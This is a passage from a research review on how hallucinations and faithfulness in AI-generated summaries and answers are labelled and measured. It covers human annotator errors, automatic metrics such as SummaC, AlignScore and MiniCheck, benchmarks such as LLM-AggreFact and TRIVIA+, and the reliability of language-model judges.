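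The audit shows that annotators passed texts containing errors, but not that they did so by averaging. About 60% of the summaries in AggreFact-CNN come from datasets whose annotators marked or classified specific errors, and the label for the whole summary was worked out afterwards. These annotators may have overlooked some errors. If a strict annotator catches each unsupported sentence 60% of the time, a summary with one such sentence passes 40% of the time, and a summary with three passes only 6% of the time. The labels then depend on the number of errors, much as they would under the mean rule, even though the annotator never meant to allow any.

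Under either explanation, "faithful" often means "few errors", so a metric that allows an occasional error can agree with the labels better than a stricter one. Clearer instructions would help with annotators who average, but catching oversights takes more checking.

The pattern persists when smaller units are judged. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on about 10,000 summary sentences that people had labelled individually, using a language model to split each sentence into about five claims. The mean again did better than the minimum for all five judges on both datasets. All the judges flagged at least one claim in 13.9% of the sentences labelled faithful in one dataset and 9.8% in the other. In a manual check of ten such sentences from each dataset, only four from the first and five from the second contained a real error. The judges were therefore wrong more often than right, and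 the correlations deserve little weight. The errors the human labellers had missed included a sentence that cited Resolution 20-0386 when the source referred to 21-0386, and another that reported a resolution had passed unanimously when the source said only that "the ayes have it".

### When models point to the error

If annotators overlook errors, a language model that points to a specific phrase might help people find them. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues tried this in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), using two older datasets of news summaries, QAGS-C (235 summaries) and SummEval (1,600). GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each read every article and summary, gave a verdict with a reason, and quoted a hallucinated phrase if they found one. Two of the researchers then judged cases where the two models' verdicts and the dataset label did not all match, reviewing all 41 from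 QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 from SummEval.

When both models disagreed with the dataset label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases on QAGS-C (about 71%) and 55 of 63 on SummEval (about 87%). Including cases in which only one model disagreed, the adjudicators changed 22 labels in QAGS-C, or 9% of the dataset.

The direction of the disagreement made a large difference. The following counts come from the percentages in the paper.

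| Both models' verdict, against the dataset label | QAGS-C: adjudicators agreed | SummEval: adjudicators agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 9 of 10 | 34 of 34 |
| Consistent with the article | 6 of 11 | 21 of 29 |

The adjudicators accepted 43 of the 44 hallucinations that both models reported, which supports the view that human annotators overlook errors. They agreed less often when the models found no error in a summary that the original annotators had faulted. In SummEval, some of the reversals from "hallucinated" to clean probably result from how researchers derived the labels. Three experts had scored each summary from 1 to 5, and a summary counted as "hallucinated" unless all three gave it a 5. If one expert had given a 4 over a minor doubt, two models could reasonably find no error.

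The near-perfect acceptance rate also calls for caution, because the adjudicators saw the models' reasons before deciding, and a plausible reason can persuade someone to accept a false error. Subbiah and colleagues gave annotators a similar list of suspected errors from GPT-4 and found them "highly influenced" by it. In one story, a curse falls on a man and ruins his child's life. GPT-4 listed the description of the child as a victim of the curse as an inconsistency, and the annotators agreed, although the child says in the story that the curse condemned them to this life. About 15 of the roughly 65 summaries that these annotators judged unfaithful were faithful according to the final labels. The 2026 adjudicators may have had better suggestions, from newer models that agreed with each other, but the study's design can't show whether those suggestions were correct or only persuasive. Comparison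 with a control group that saw the same summaries without the models' reasons would have helped distinguish the two.

Other features of the design favoured the models. The adjudicators were the paper's first and last authors, who had no earlier experience with hallucination research and applied their own definitions of hallucination. They disagreed with each other on 12% of the QAGS-C cases and 17% of those from SummEval, and tried to settle these disagreements by discussion. If that failed, the dataset label, the two models and the two adjudicators each counted as one vote, and the majority decided. So if the adjudicators were divided and the models gave the same answer, that answer always won by three votes to two.

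Nobody rechecked the cases where the models and the dataset label all agreed, 194 in QAGS-C and about 1,360 in SummEval. If the label and the models were all wrong in the same way, the error stayed in the data and the models' answers still counted as correct. Atasoy and colleagues report that Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.66% to 96.17% under the new labels. Its true accuracy could well be lower, because the researchers checked labels only where a correction could help at least one model.

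The study gives good reason to think that a noticeable share of the labels in these datasets are wrong. It does not show that the models judge faithfulness better than careful people would without help, because the careful people in the study had help from the models.

### Oversight or ambiguity?

People can disagree about a label without anyone having made a mistake. In one of the Reddit stories, a girl visits a stray terrier each day and says "I'll see you tomorrow" with such feeling that the dog thinks Tomorrow is his name. A summary describes "a small terrier named Tomorrow". Subbiah and colleagues count this as an error because the reader can infer that it isn't really his name, but another reader might accept it, since the story gives the dog no other. The line about Karen is clearly an error, because the summary attributes it to a different man than the story does.

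Discussion among annotators helps to distinguish oversights from real ambiguity. If one annotator has overlooked something, another can point it out, but if the text supports two readings, they may still disagree after hearing each other's reasons. Bao and colleagues had 11 annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, label the FaithBench summaries. In the first round the annotators worked alone, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was sometimes as low as 0, which is no better than chance. Agreement rose sharply in the second round, when they discussed their disagreements and were encouraged to keep their labels if they were confident.

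Even after the discussion, agreement depended on which labels were compared. Alpha was 0.748 for the two clearest categories, summaries with no hallucination and those with an "unwanted" one. It fell to 0.679 when the comparison also grouped acceptable, "benign" hallucinations with the clean summaries, and to 0.58 with "questionable" cases as a third category. Bao and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that borderline hallucinations are subjective.

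That seems right, although discussion doesn't perfectly separate oversight from ambiguity. Annotators sometimes give way to a confident colleague, and if two annotators both miss an error, they won't discuss it. Ambiguity is also probably less common in ordinary summaries than in FaithBench, which concentrates on hard cases. Even so, agreement among specialists was near zero in the first round and then improved greatly, which suggests that much of the initial disagreement was oversight.

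The distinction affects how researchers should handle a split vote. When most annotators overlook an error, the minority may be the only ones who read carefully, as with the story errors that just one procedure caught, and a majority vote would discard the right answer. When a sentence is ambiguous, there may be no right answer, and the split is itself useful information about the text.

Annotators agree much better when they have a verified answer to check against. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect hallucinations in Arabic answers to questions. One of its datasets has 14,059 answers from 17 language models to 827 questions. Two annotators compared each answer with a verified solution and its supporting evidence. Cohen's kappa, calculated separately for each model, ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. In a second dataset, kappa was 0.92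 for whether an answer was hallucinated, 0.86 for the broad type of hallucination and 0.80 for the detailed type.

The verified solution settles cases on which annotators might otherwise disagree. One question was when the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University. He graduated in 1945, but from the University of Damascus. A model answered "In the year 1945", giving the correct year without correcting the university. With the solution, annotators can see that the model accepted a false premise, and the dataset labels the answer as hallucinated. Under the guidelines, a wrong answer that expressed uncertainty counted as an ordinary error and not as a hallucination.

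These annotators were judging factuality, which doesn't by itself guarantee high agreement. The two people who checked biographies for *Truth in Contrast* also judged whether claims were true, but had to find the evidence themselves on the web. Their kappa was 0.73 for the English texts and 0.76 for the German, though they agreed perfectly on 71 claims from the Hindi texts. The samples are small, but they suggest that a ready-made answer and clear rules account for much of the difference in agreement.

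Judging whether a summary is faithful is harder than checking an answer against a known solution. The annotator has the source but no list of the statements it supports, and must find the relevant passage and decide whether an inference goes beyond what it supports. A kappa of 0.94 for answers checked against known solutions therefore doesn't indicate how reliable faithfulness labels for summaries are.

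### The effect of a confident tone

An annotator who can't check everything may rely on how a text sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by giving language models hidden instructions about style. The models were told to write with authority, to sound cautious and uncertain, to use technical vocabulary, or to use short words suitable for a child. They produced 1,500 texts by summarising news articles, writing product descriptions and answering how-to questions.

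Crowdworkers marked which types of error each text contained. One type, "inconsistency", covered misrepresenting information in the request, which for a summary includes the article. Because an instruction about style might also change how many errors a model makes, the researchers themselves labelled 300 texts for each type of error to estimate the true rates.

Compared with the researchers, the crowdworkers underreported both factual errors and inconsistencies, more so in assertive texts and less so in cautious ones. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious texts than in texts written without any style instruction, but the crowdworkers found more, apparently because the hesitant tone made accurate statements look doubtful.

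Complex language had less effect. The crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors did not vary significantly with complexity, although the researchers found fewer errors in the complex texts. The experiment didn't test whether smooth, grammatical writing hides errors, because Hosking and colleagues dropped fluency after finding fluency errors in under 1% of the texts in an earlier round. The people who provided the "expert" labels knew the hypothesis, and the models date from 2023. The bias plausibly runs in the same direction for current models, but its size may have changed.

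The earlier round showed that a poor overall impression can also affect judgements of specific faults. The researchers included some responses that belonged to a different prompt. The mismatch made these responses obviously irrelevant, but no less factually accurate or consistent with themselves. The crowdworkers still marked them down for factual errors and self-contradiction. They had been paying attention, since they scored the mismatched response lower more than 97% of the time.

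Crowdworkers may rate a system that states everything confidently as more faithful than one that hedges, even when both misrepresent the source equally often. Annotators who share this bias can agree closely with each other, so a high kappa does not rule it out.

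## How do automatic metrics check a text against its source?

A short example shows how automatic metrics work and where they go wrong. Suppose the source is:

> The council approved the budget on Tuesday after two members objected.

A system summarises it as:

> Two members approved the budget on Tuesday.

The summary is unfaithful because the council gave the approval, while the two members objected. In the scheme that Li and colleagues use, this is an intrinsic entity error, because the sentence has the wrong subject and that subject comes from the source.

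### Counting shared words

The oldest metrics count overlap. Word precision is the share of the summary's words that also occur in the source:

precision = (summary words found in the source) / (all summary words) = 7/7 = 100%

Counting pairs of neighbouring words barely helps. Of the summary's six pairs, all but "members approved" occur in the source. The faithful paraphrase "Councillors passed the spending plan despite two objections" shares only two of its eight words with the source, and no pairs. The false summary therefore scores far higher on overlap than the true one, which helps explain why ROUGE correlated so weakly with human judgements of faithfulness in the BBC experiment.

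Some metrics check only for names in the summary that are missing from the source. The council summary has no such names, so it passes. BERTScore replaces each word with a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context, and measures how similar the two texts' vectors are. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) point out in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* that sentences on the same subject can have very similar vectors and still state different facts.

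Fact extraction does better on this example. A program turns each text into triples of subject, verb and object, and (council, approved, budget) doesn't match (two members, approved, budget). But the method depends on extracting the triples correctly, and it works poorly on anything a text only implies.

### Does the source entail the summary?

One text entails another if the second must be true, or very likely is, whenever the first is true. Entailment models learn from pairs of sentences that people have labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither. Given a new pair, the model returns a probability for each label. A faithfulness metric gives the model the source as the first text and the summary as the second.

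Early attempts worked badly, partly because models trained on single sentences had to judge whole articles. In an example from Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that an article entailed a three-sentence summary, although the last sentence had no support. SummaC instead compares the texts sentence by sentence. If Eᵢⱼ is the probability that source sentence i entails summary sentence j, and the summary has N sentences, the simpler version of the metric is

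score = (1/N) Σⱼ maxᵢ Eᵢⱼ

For each summary sentence, the metric keeps the highest support score from any source sentence, then averages these scores across the summary. In the example, the three highest scores are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. The score of 0.04 identifies the bad sentence, but the average hides it. If the council error were one sentence in an otherwise accurate summary, that summary could pass for the same reason. Human labels for whole summaries may be lenient in the same way.

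Splitting the source into sentences can also make a metric miss support that is spread across several of them. Suppose the source read "The council approved the budget on Tuesday. Two members objected." The summary "The council approved the budget although two members objected" would be faithful, but no single source sentence entails it. AlignScore reduces this risk by using larger pieces. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), AlignScore cuts the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or parts of words), scores each summary sentence against the chunk that best supports it, and averages those scores.

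Larger chunks don't remove the problem. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) split documents into 500-token chunks for a checker that can read them whole. On documents longer than 500 words, the checker accepted fewer claims when it read in chunks, and the drop was concentrated in claims whose wording came from more than one chunk.

Checking a text against only the start of its source works less well than checking it against the whole source. Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, ran an entailment model on summaries of documents with a median length of 3,458 characters. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random hallucinated text as more suspect than a random faithful one, so 0.5 is chance. AUC was 0.567 with the first 800 characters of each source and 0.629 with the first 1,600. It fell to 0.577 with 3,200 characters, which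 was more than the model was designed to take. Splitting the whole source into chunks and averaging, as SummaC does, raised AUC to 0.683 but needed about 20 times as many runs of the model.

None of this matters for the council example, which has one source sentence and one summary sentence. The result depends entirely on whether the model detects the change of subject, and shared words often cause such models to make errors. Godbole and Jia tested five checkers and grouped claims by the share of their word pairs that occur in the source. For the council summary, that share is five-sixths. In summarisation and long answers to questions, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the highest overlap. They also tended to reject faithful claims that used different words from the source.

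Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, found the same weakness in a small model they trained to explain its verdicts. Its most common error on general claims was accepting a claim because its wording was similar to the document's. They also give an example of the opposite error, in which another checker rejected "Water boils at 100C" because the document said 212F.

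Training data can make a model less dependent on wording. FactCC, an entailment-style classifier from 2020, was trained to tell faithful sentences from unfaithful ones. Its training examples were sentences altered by rules, some of which kept the meaning (such as paraphrasing) and some of which changed it (such as negation). Whether it catches the council error depends on whether those examples trained it to check who did what.

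*MiniCheck* (2024) describes a more demanding way to create training examples. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only in combination. If the claim is that the council approved the budget, the sentences might be "The council passed item 4" and "Item 4 was the budget." GPT-4 then wrote one document containing both sentences and another that left one out. The first document supports the claim and the second probably doesn't, so the model has to read the document to get the answer right. The best MiniCheck model came close to GPT-4's accuracy on a test set of about 13,000 claims, for $0.24 instead of $107.

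### Do both texts give the same answers?

Question-answering metrics, such as QAGS and QAFactEval, use one model to write questions and another to answer them, once from the source and once from the summary. The score is the share of questions with matching answers:

score = (questions with matching answers) / (all questions)

For the council summary, the questions and answers might be:

| Question | Answer from the summary | Answer from the source |
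|---|---|---|
| Who approved the budget? | Two members | The council |
| What did two members approve? | The budget | The budget |
| When did two members approve the budget? | Tuesday | Tuesday |

The first question exposes the error, but the score is still 2/3. The other two questions falsely assume that the members approved the budget, and a model searching the source for a likely answer may not notice. If it did, it would find no answer to either question, and the score would be 0. Without the first question, the score could be 100%. So one false sentence can get almost any score, depending on which questions one model writes and how carefully another answers them. Malin and colleagues identify this dependence on two other models as a general weakness of the approach.

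Questions drawn from the summary test whether the source supports its content. If the questions come from the source instead, such as "Who objected?", they also penalise omissions, even though a summary that leaves out the objections is still faithful. Comparing answers can also introduce errors, since "the council" and "councillors" mean the same thing here but don't match word for word.

These metrics are also slow. In Laban and colleagues' test, one of them, QuestEval, processed about 23 documents a minute, while the simpler version of SummaC processed 435 on the same hardware.

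### How many claims have support?

Claim-based methods split a text into short statements, check each one against the source, and calculate the share that the source supports. Krishna and colleagues recommend a similar clause-by-clause score for human annotators.

The best-known example is FActScore, from 2023. It tests biographies that a model writes from memory against documents retrieved afterwards, so it measures factuality. The same calculation measures faithfulness if the documents are the source the model was given. *MiniCheck* reports that a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 such claims. Checking each claim against five documents takes 130 to 205 judgements.

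As with human judgements, the score depends on how the text is split. The council summary could become any of these sets of claims:

| Claims | Supported |
|---|---|
| Two members approved the budget. The approval came on Tuesday. | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Someone approved the budget. The approval came on Tuesday. Two members gave the approval. | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Someone approved the budget. The approval came on Tuesday. Two members took part. | 3 of 3 (100%) |

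The last split is careless because it loses the link between the members and the approval. Each of its claims is still true, because the members did take part, by objecting. A claim method also needs something to judge each claim, usually an entailment model or a prompted language model, so that model's mistakes affect the result.

Splitting sentences into claims doesn't clearly make the verdicts more accurate. *MiniCheck* tested this by accepting a sentence only if every claim in it had support. Accuracy rose by 0.3 points for GPT-4 and 1.1 for AlignScore but fell by 1.4 for the best MiniCheck model, while the cost rose by a factor of two to four. The main benefit is that a user can see which part of a sentence failed the check.

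Splitting a longer summary into sentences seems more useful. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe a checker, sold by their company, that asks several AI models about each part of a text. It correctly judged 15 news summaries that one of those models had misjudged when reading them whole. AI agents that analyzed the errors attributed eight of these to reading the summary one sentence at a time, but no person checked their analysis.

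### Testing the metrics

Meta-evaluation tests a metric, usually against human labels. One of the main collections for this is LLM-AggreFact. *MiniCheck* introduced it with 10 datasets, and it now has 11. Its test set contains 29,320 claims, each with a document and a human label of supported or unsupported. Most claims are single sentences, but in AggreFact-CNN each claim is a whole summary.

Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure when most claims are supported, so LLM-AggreFact uses balanced accuracy:

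balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected)

AggreFact-CNN has 501 supported summaries and 57 unsupported ones. The table compares GauntletScore with one of the models it uses and with a program that accepts everything. Some figures are calculated from percentages in Hobbs and Hinson's paper.

| Checker | Supported, accepted | Unsupported, rejected | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
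|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 501 | 0 | 89.8% | 50.0% |
| One model alone | 488 | 21 | 91.2% | 67.1% |
| GauntletScore | 476 | 33 | 91.2% | 76.5% |

A checker that accepts every summary gets almost 90% of the verdicts right but catches no errors. The other two checkers have the same accuracy as each other, but GauntletScore catches 12 more unsupported summaries and wrongly rejects 12 more supported ones. GauntletScore has the higher balanced accuracy because 12 is a much larger share of the 57 unsupported summaries than of the 501 supported ones.

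The next table gives average balanced accuracy on the ten original datasets, so that results from 2024 and November 2026 can be compared. The 2026 averages are calculated from the published scores for each dataset.

| Checker | Method | Tested | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | Question answering | 2024 | 66.5% |
| SummaC, simpler version | Entailment by sentence | 2024 | 67.9% |
| AlignScore | Entailment by chunk | 2024 | 70.4% |
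| MiniCheck, best model | Entailment, synthetic training data | 2024 | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | Prompted language model | 2024 | 75.3% |
| nimble-v4-max | Model that returns a probability for a fixed-choice question | 2026 | 78.4% |
| GauntletScore | Several models, claim in parts | 2026 | 78.7% |

Progress has been slow, at little more than three points in over two years. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions, there has been almost no progress. GPT-4 scored 59.2% in 2024, and the six leading published systems in 2026 scored between 59.0% and 60.6%.

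Errors in the human labels may be part of the reason. After checking cases where GPT-4 disagreed with the labels, *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) concluded that at least 6% of the labels in its AggreFact news benchmark were wrong. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) also found wrong labels and ambiguous examples in fact-verification benchmarks, and built a cleaner collection by correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples.

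The order of the top two scores means very little. GauntletScore averages 79.51% across all 11 datasets, and nimble-v4-max averages 79.45%. A different verdict on one of AggreFact-CNN's 57 unsupported summaries would move the overall average by 0.08 points, more than the 0.06-point gap between them. Hobbs and Hinson themselves describe the two as statistically indistinguishable.

Rankings can also change between benchmarks. The trained version of Laban and colleagues' SummaC scored higher than the simpler version on their own benchmark in 2021 (74.4% to 72.1%), but lower on LLM-AggreFact (62.1% to 67.9%). The 2021 test used a separate cut-off score for each dataset and the later one did not, which may account for some of the reversal, but a user with new data would also lack a cut-off chosen for that data.

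A high score is also limited evidence of a checker's ability. Rao and Callison-Burch had GPT-4o-mini explain its verdicts on LLM-AggreFact's development set and found that most required only finding a matching passage, while few required step-by-step checking or arithmetic. They probably overstate how easy the collection is, because they dropped the 21% of examples on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the human label, and these are likely to include many of the hard ones. Their conclusion still seems right for much of the collection.

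### From verdicts to error rates

Researchers often want to know how frequently a system hallucinates, and a checker with high balanced accuracy can still estimate this rate badly. In the RAGTruth part of LLM-AggreFact, human labels mark 15,102 claims as supported and 1,269 (8%) as unsupported. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy there is 87.8%. It rejects about 1,150 of the unsupported claims, but also about 2,280 supported ones, so roughly two out of three rejections are false alarms. Using the share of rejected claims as the hallucination rate would give 21% instead of 8%.

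On AggreFact-CNN, the same checker rejects 58 summaries, close to the dataset's 57 unsupported summaries. Only 33 of the rejected summaries are unsupported. The totals nearly match by luck, because the checker wrongly rejects 25 supported summaries and misses 24 unsupported ones.

Godbole and Jia found that checkers with similar scores can err in opposite directions. On summaries of interviews, all five checkers they tested had a balanced accuracy of 68% to 72%, but GPT-4-turbo underestimated the room for improvement by 12.3 points and one of the MiniCheck models overestimated it by 11.2 points.

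Comparisons between systems were more reliable, but still contained errors. GPT-4-turbo misjudged 26% of pairs of systems on average, and the best open checker misjudged 20%. The checkers either found a significant difference where the human labels showed none or missed one that the labels showed. None reversed the direction of a significant difference. A metric may therefore provide good enough evidence of a large gap between two systems even when its estimate of either system's error rate is wrong.

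### TRIVIA+ and long sources

Most documents in LLM-AggreFact are short, with more than two-thirds under 400 words. Chen and colleagues built TRIVIA+ to test detectors on longer sources, using errors that language models made without being told to. Each example has a question, a reference text and a model's answer. The reference texts have a median length of 2,800 characters and a maximum of 94,000.

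The questions came from five existing datasets, including web searches, medical documents and Wikipedia. To find likely hallucinations, the researchers kept questions on which a large commercial model's answer shared few words with the correct answer. They then had two smaller models, Gemma-7b and Mixtral 8x7b, answer the same questions. Of the resulting 3,224 answers, 1,123 (35%) were unfaithful. Because of how the questions were selected, the 35% does not measure how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use.

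Annotators labelled every sentence of each answer as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. The last label covers remarks such as "The answer is based on my understanding of the article". Under the strict guidelines, a sentence that calls Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar counts as "not mentioned" if the article refers only to "Docter", even though the sentence is true. One contradicted or unmentioned sentence makes the whole answer unfaithful.

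Because the 18 annotators were only about 77% accurate individually, even after two rounds of training, the researchers collected several labels for each sentence:

1. In the first round, two annotators labelled each example. If they disagreed, two more joined them, and if at least three of the four still didn't agree, another two did.
2. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate each annotator's reliability and removed several of the weakest.
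3. Three of the remaining annotators labelled each example in the other two-thirds of the data.

Focusing effort on visible disagreements is sensible, but escalation can't catch errors that the first two annotators share. When two annotators agreed, their measured accuracy was 89%, so about one in nine of their shared labels would be wrong. Agreement was modest in cases with three votes, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46.

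Chen and colleagues then compared several detectors, including a language model, Mistral-7B, which they trained separately on each dataset. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated) with recall (the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives the trained detector's results on questions and answers from three datasets.

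| Dataset | Origin of the hallucinations | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, instructed to write them | 99.6% | 0.999 |
| RAGTruth | Models' ordinary answers | 67.1% | 0.871 |
| TRIVIA+ | Models' ordinary answers | 66.3% | 0.777 |

Elsewhere the paper gives a range of 66% to 69% for natural hallucinations. The upper figure probably comes from a prompted judge, which reached 69.4% on TRIVIA+ without training.

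F1 tends to be lower when hallucinations are rarer, and they make up half of HaluEval but only 35% of TRIVIA+. But AUC, which doesn't depend on that share, also falls sharply, so the lower share doesn't fully explain the difference. The scores on natural hallucinations may even be too high, since the researchers chose the trained detector's cut-off using the test data.

Source length explains little of the gap between HaluEval and TRIVIA+. Even on TRIVIA+ sources under 1,000 characters, the trained detector's F1 was only 72.5%. It dropped to 50.4% above 5,000 characters, partly because hallucinations were less common among answers based on long texts (28% against 40%). The researchers had also removed the longest 16% of examples from the training data, so the detector was trained on few very long sources.

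Wrong labels can't account for the whole gap either. If 11% of the labels were wrong, a perfect detector would still score 89% accuracy, but the trained detector scored 72.7%. The amount of training data may matter more, since HaluEval has 20,000 examples, about six times as many as TRIVIA+.

### Why artificial errors mislead

A detector can do well on HaluEval without checking whether the source supports the answer. As with HaluEval's summaries, ChatGPT wrote the false answers and the correct ones come from an existing dataset, so a trained detector can learn to recognise which answers ChatGPT wrote. When Chen and colleagues plotted numerical representations of the examples, hallucinations and faithful answers were separate in HaluEval but mixed together in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+.

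Faujdar and Kadvani found an even simpler clue in HaluEval, whose false answers tend to share more wording with the source than its correct ones. They treated high overlap as a sign of hallucination. On questions and answers, this gave an AUC of 0.817, slightly better than the 0.795 of their entailment model. The rule would make no sense in practice, because although it would flag the council summary, it would score an exact copy of the source sentence as even more likely to be a hallucination.

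Labels can be artificial too, even when the errors are natural. Chen and colleagues tested one prompted detector on TRIVIA+ and found that its F1 was 92.9% against labels from a language model but 69.2% against human labels. The model's labels matched the human ones only about 75% of the time, so the detector was mostly reproducing another model's labels, including the wrong ones.

The researchers trained and tested on the same dataset each time, so the study doesn't show directly that a detector trained on artificial errors fails on natural ones. They leave tests across datasets to future work. FactCC, which was trained on sentences altered by rule, offers some evidence. In Laban and colleagues' comparison, its balanced accuracy was 75.9% on real summaries labelled by its creators, but between 57.6% and 63.1% on five other collections.

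MiniCheck was also trained partly on artificial examples, and it outperformed the older metrics on human-labelled claims. These examples pair the same claim with one document that supports it and another that doesn't, so the detector can't judge the claim from its wording alone. Artificial errors can therefore be useful for training if a detector has to use the source to find them, but they are a poor substitute in testing for errors that systems actually make.

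## Can language models replace human judges?

An LLM judge can now do most of the labelling in a faithfulness study for a small fraction of what human annotators cost, but its labels can't yet serve as the standard against which other labels are checked. Current judges with the same overall accuracy make very different mistakes, and researchers can learn which mistakes a judge makes only by comparing its labels with careful human ones on the same kind of text.

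### From prompt to score

A judge's prompt normally contains the source, the text to assess and a rubric that defines the errors to look for and the possible scores. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested judges with and without the source. In one comparison, the judges' balanced accuracy was at most 58.7% without the source and at least 77.5% with it. Access to the source mattered more than the choice of model. Claude Opus had an F1 of 0.217 without the source, lower than Gemini's 0.336 with it.

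The meaning of a score depends on the rubric. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, asked judges to score texts for the travel company Expedia and give their reasons. The rubric covered whether the source supports the facts, whether the adjectives match those in the source, whether the text adds outside knowledge, and whether the tone matches. A text with every fact right could therefore lose marks for tone. The adjective rule also conflicted with one task, writing property descriptions, in which the system was free to choose expressive adjectives. All the judges had trouble with those descriptions.

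A judge can give one verdict for the whole text or one for each sentence or claim. In the second case, researchers combine the verdicts by taking the lowest or, more leniently, the average. If they take the lowest, one mistaken verdict can fail a faithful text. GPT-4, a 2023 model, gave the lowest score to 6.8% of 1,393 sentences that Jing and colleagues considered faithful, mostly because a sentence looked incomplete on its own. For example, it marked down "No further assistance was requested" for missing the essence of a conversation, which is a criticism of what the sentence omitted. If such errors were independent, taking the lowest verdict would fail about 30% of faithful five-sentence summaries.

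### How common are LLM judges?

Two surveys from 2026 differ widely on how common LLM judges are. In their keyword study, Schmidtová and colleagues found 19 papers with an LLM judge in 2023, 109 in 2024 and 224 in 2025. Their figures imply that roughly 14% of papers used a judge in 2025, since 5.5% of that year's papers used one without any human evaluation, and such papers make up 38.6% of all judge papers. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, the later version of *Order in the Evaluation Court*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) put the share at 46%, compared with 43% for human evaluation.

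| | Schmidtová and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Venues in 2025 | Nine | Four conferences |
| Tasks | 13, with translation more than half of the corpus | 30, with translation about a quarter |
| Definition of a judge | A named, instruction-tuned model that evaluates output | A prompted model that gives a written assessment and a score |
| Detection | A model's name followed by a verb such as "evaluates" or "rates" | Three language models read each paper and a fourth checks the result |
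| Papers with a judge, 2025 | 224 (roughly 14%) | 46% |
| Papers with human evaluation | 34% to 42% every year since 2018 | 43% in 2025, down from 51% |

Translation explains part of the gap, because translation researchers have hardly adopted language-model judges. If none of the translation papers in Yang and colleagues' corpus used one, the rate among the corpus's other papers would be about 61%. In a corpus that was half translation papers, the overall rate would then be about 31%, still twice the share in the keyword study.

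The search pattern probably accounts for much of the rest. It could miss a paper that says "we score the outputs with GPT-4", because the verb comes before the model's name. Schmidtová and colleagues designed their patterns to avoid false matches and describe their counts as a conservative lower bound. Yang and colleagues' method overcounts. In a check against 110 hand-labelled papers, it found every paper that used a model as a judge, but 16% of the papers it identified did not use one. Removing that proportion would still leave about 39%, so their figure is likely to be closer to the truth for the tasks they cover. Errors of this size are larger than the three-point lead over human evaluation, so it is safer to say that the two methods are now about equally common.

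In the surveys, most papers that use a language model as a judge also include human evaluation (61% in the keyword study and 64%, or 433 of 679, in Yang and colleagues' corpus). After allowing for year, task and venue, Yang and colleagues found that papers with a model judge were 1.28 times as likely as others to include human evaluation. This may only be because careful researchers use more kinds of evaluation, but it doesn't look like models are replacing people wholesale. Question answering may be an exception, since human evaluation there has fallen steeply as model judges have spread.

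### Do judges agree with people?

Of the 679 papers that used a language model as a judge, 254 (37%) explicitly compared its verdicts with human ones. Another 179 used both model and human judges but reported no comparison. Three-quarters of these had measured at least one criterion both ways, so they probably had the data for a comparison. Schmidtová and colleagues report a higher figure, with 86% of papers that use both methods mentioning validation or manual checking, but a mention of checking is weaker evidence than a reported comparison.

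Yang and colleagues also read 70 papers by hand and examined the results of such comparisons. The language models' scores correlated fairly well with people's for overall quality, but the median correlation for fluency and coherence was near or below 0.4. Those figures do not apply to faithfulness, which the paper does not name among the weak criteria. In its recommendations, the paper describes the evidence for judging faithfulness as "thin". Judging faithfulness may be easier than judging coherence because the model has a document to check against, but the model also has to read that document correctly.

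More direct evidence comes from Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*. They had nine models turn short lists of facts into sentences in four languages, and five judge set-ups score the results from 1 to 5. The researchers also scored 648 outputs themselves, using 540 to refine the judge's instructions and 108 as a fresh test. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. On the 108 test outputs, kappa was 0.76 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.71 for Kimi K3, but only 0.35 for DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, even though they had refined the instructions using DeepSeek. The better judges matched the human score exactly about 70% of the time. The rubric also penalised omissions and text in the wrong language, so the scores reflect more than strict faithfulness.

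Agreement can be higher on single claims. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) tested three language-model judges on whether sources supported claims in AI search answers. The judges matched one human annotator on 90% to 95% of 101 claims, and Gemini 3 Flash flagged all 46 that the annotator considered unsupported. Two annotators agreed with each other on only 88% of another 49 claims. Results are worse on harder material. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) report in *SANE* that their faithfulness judge had an AUC of 0.707 on FaithBench. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) found that GPT judges missed 90.7% of the hallucinations in a mental-health chatbot's responses.

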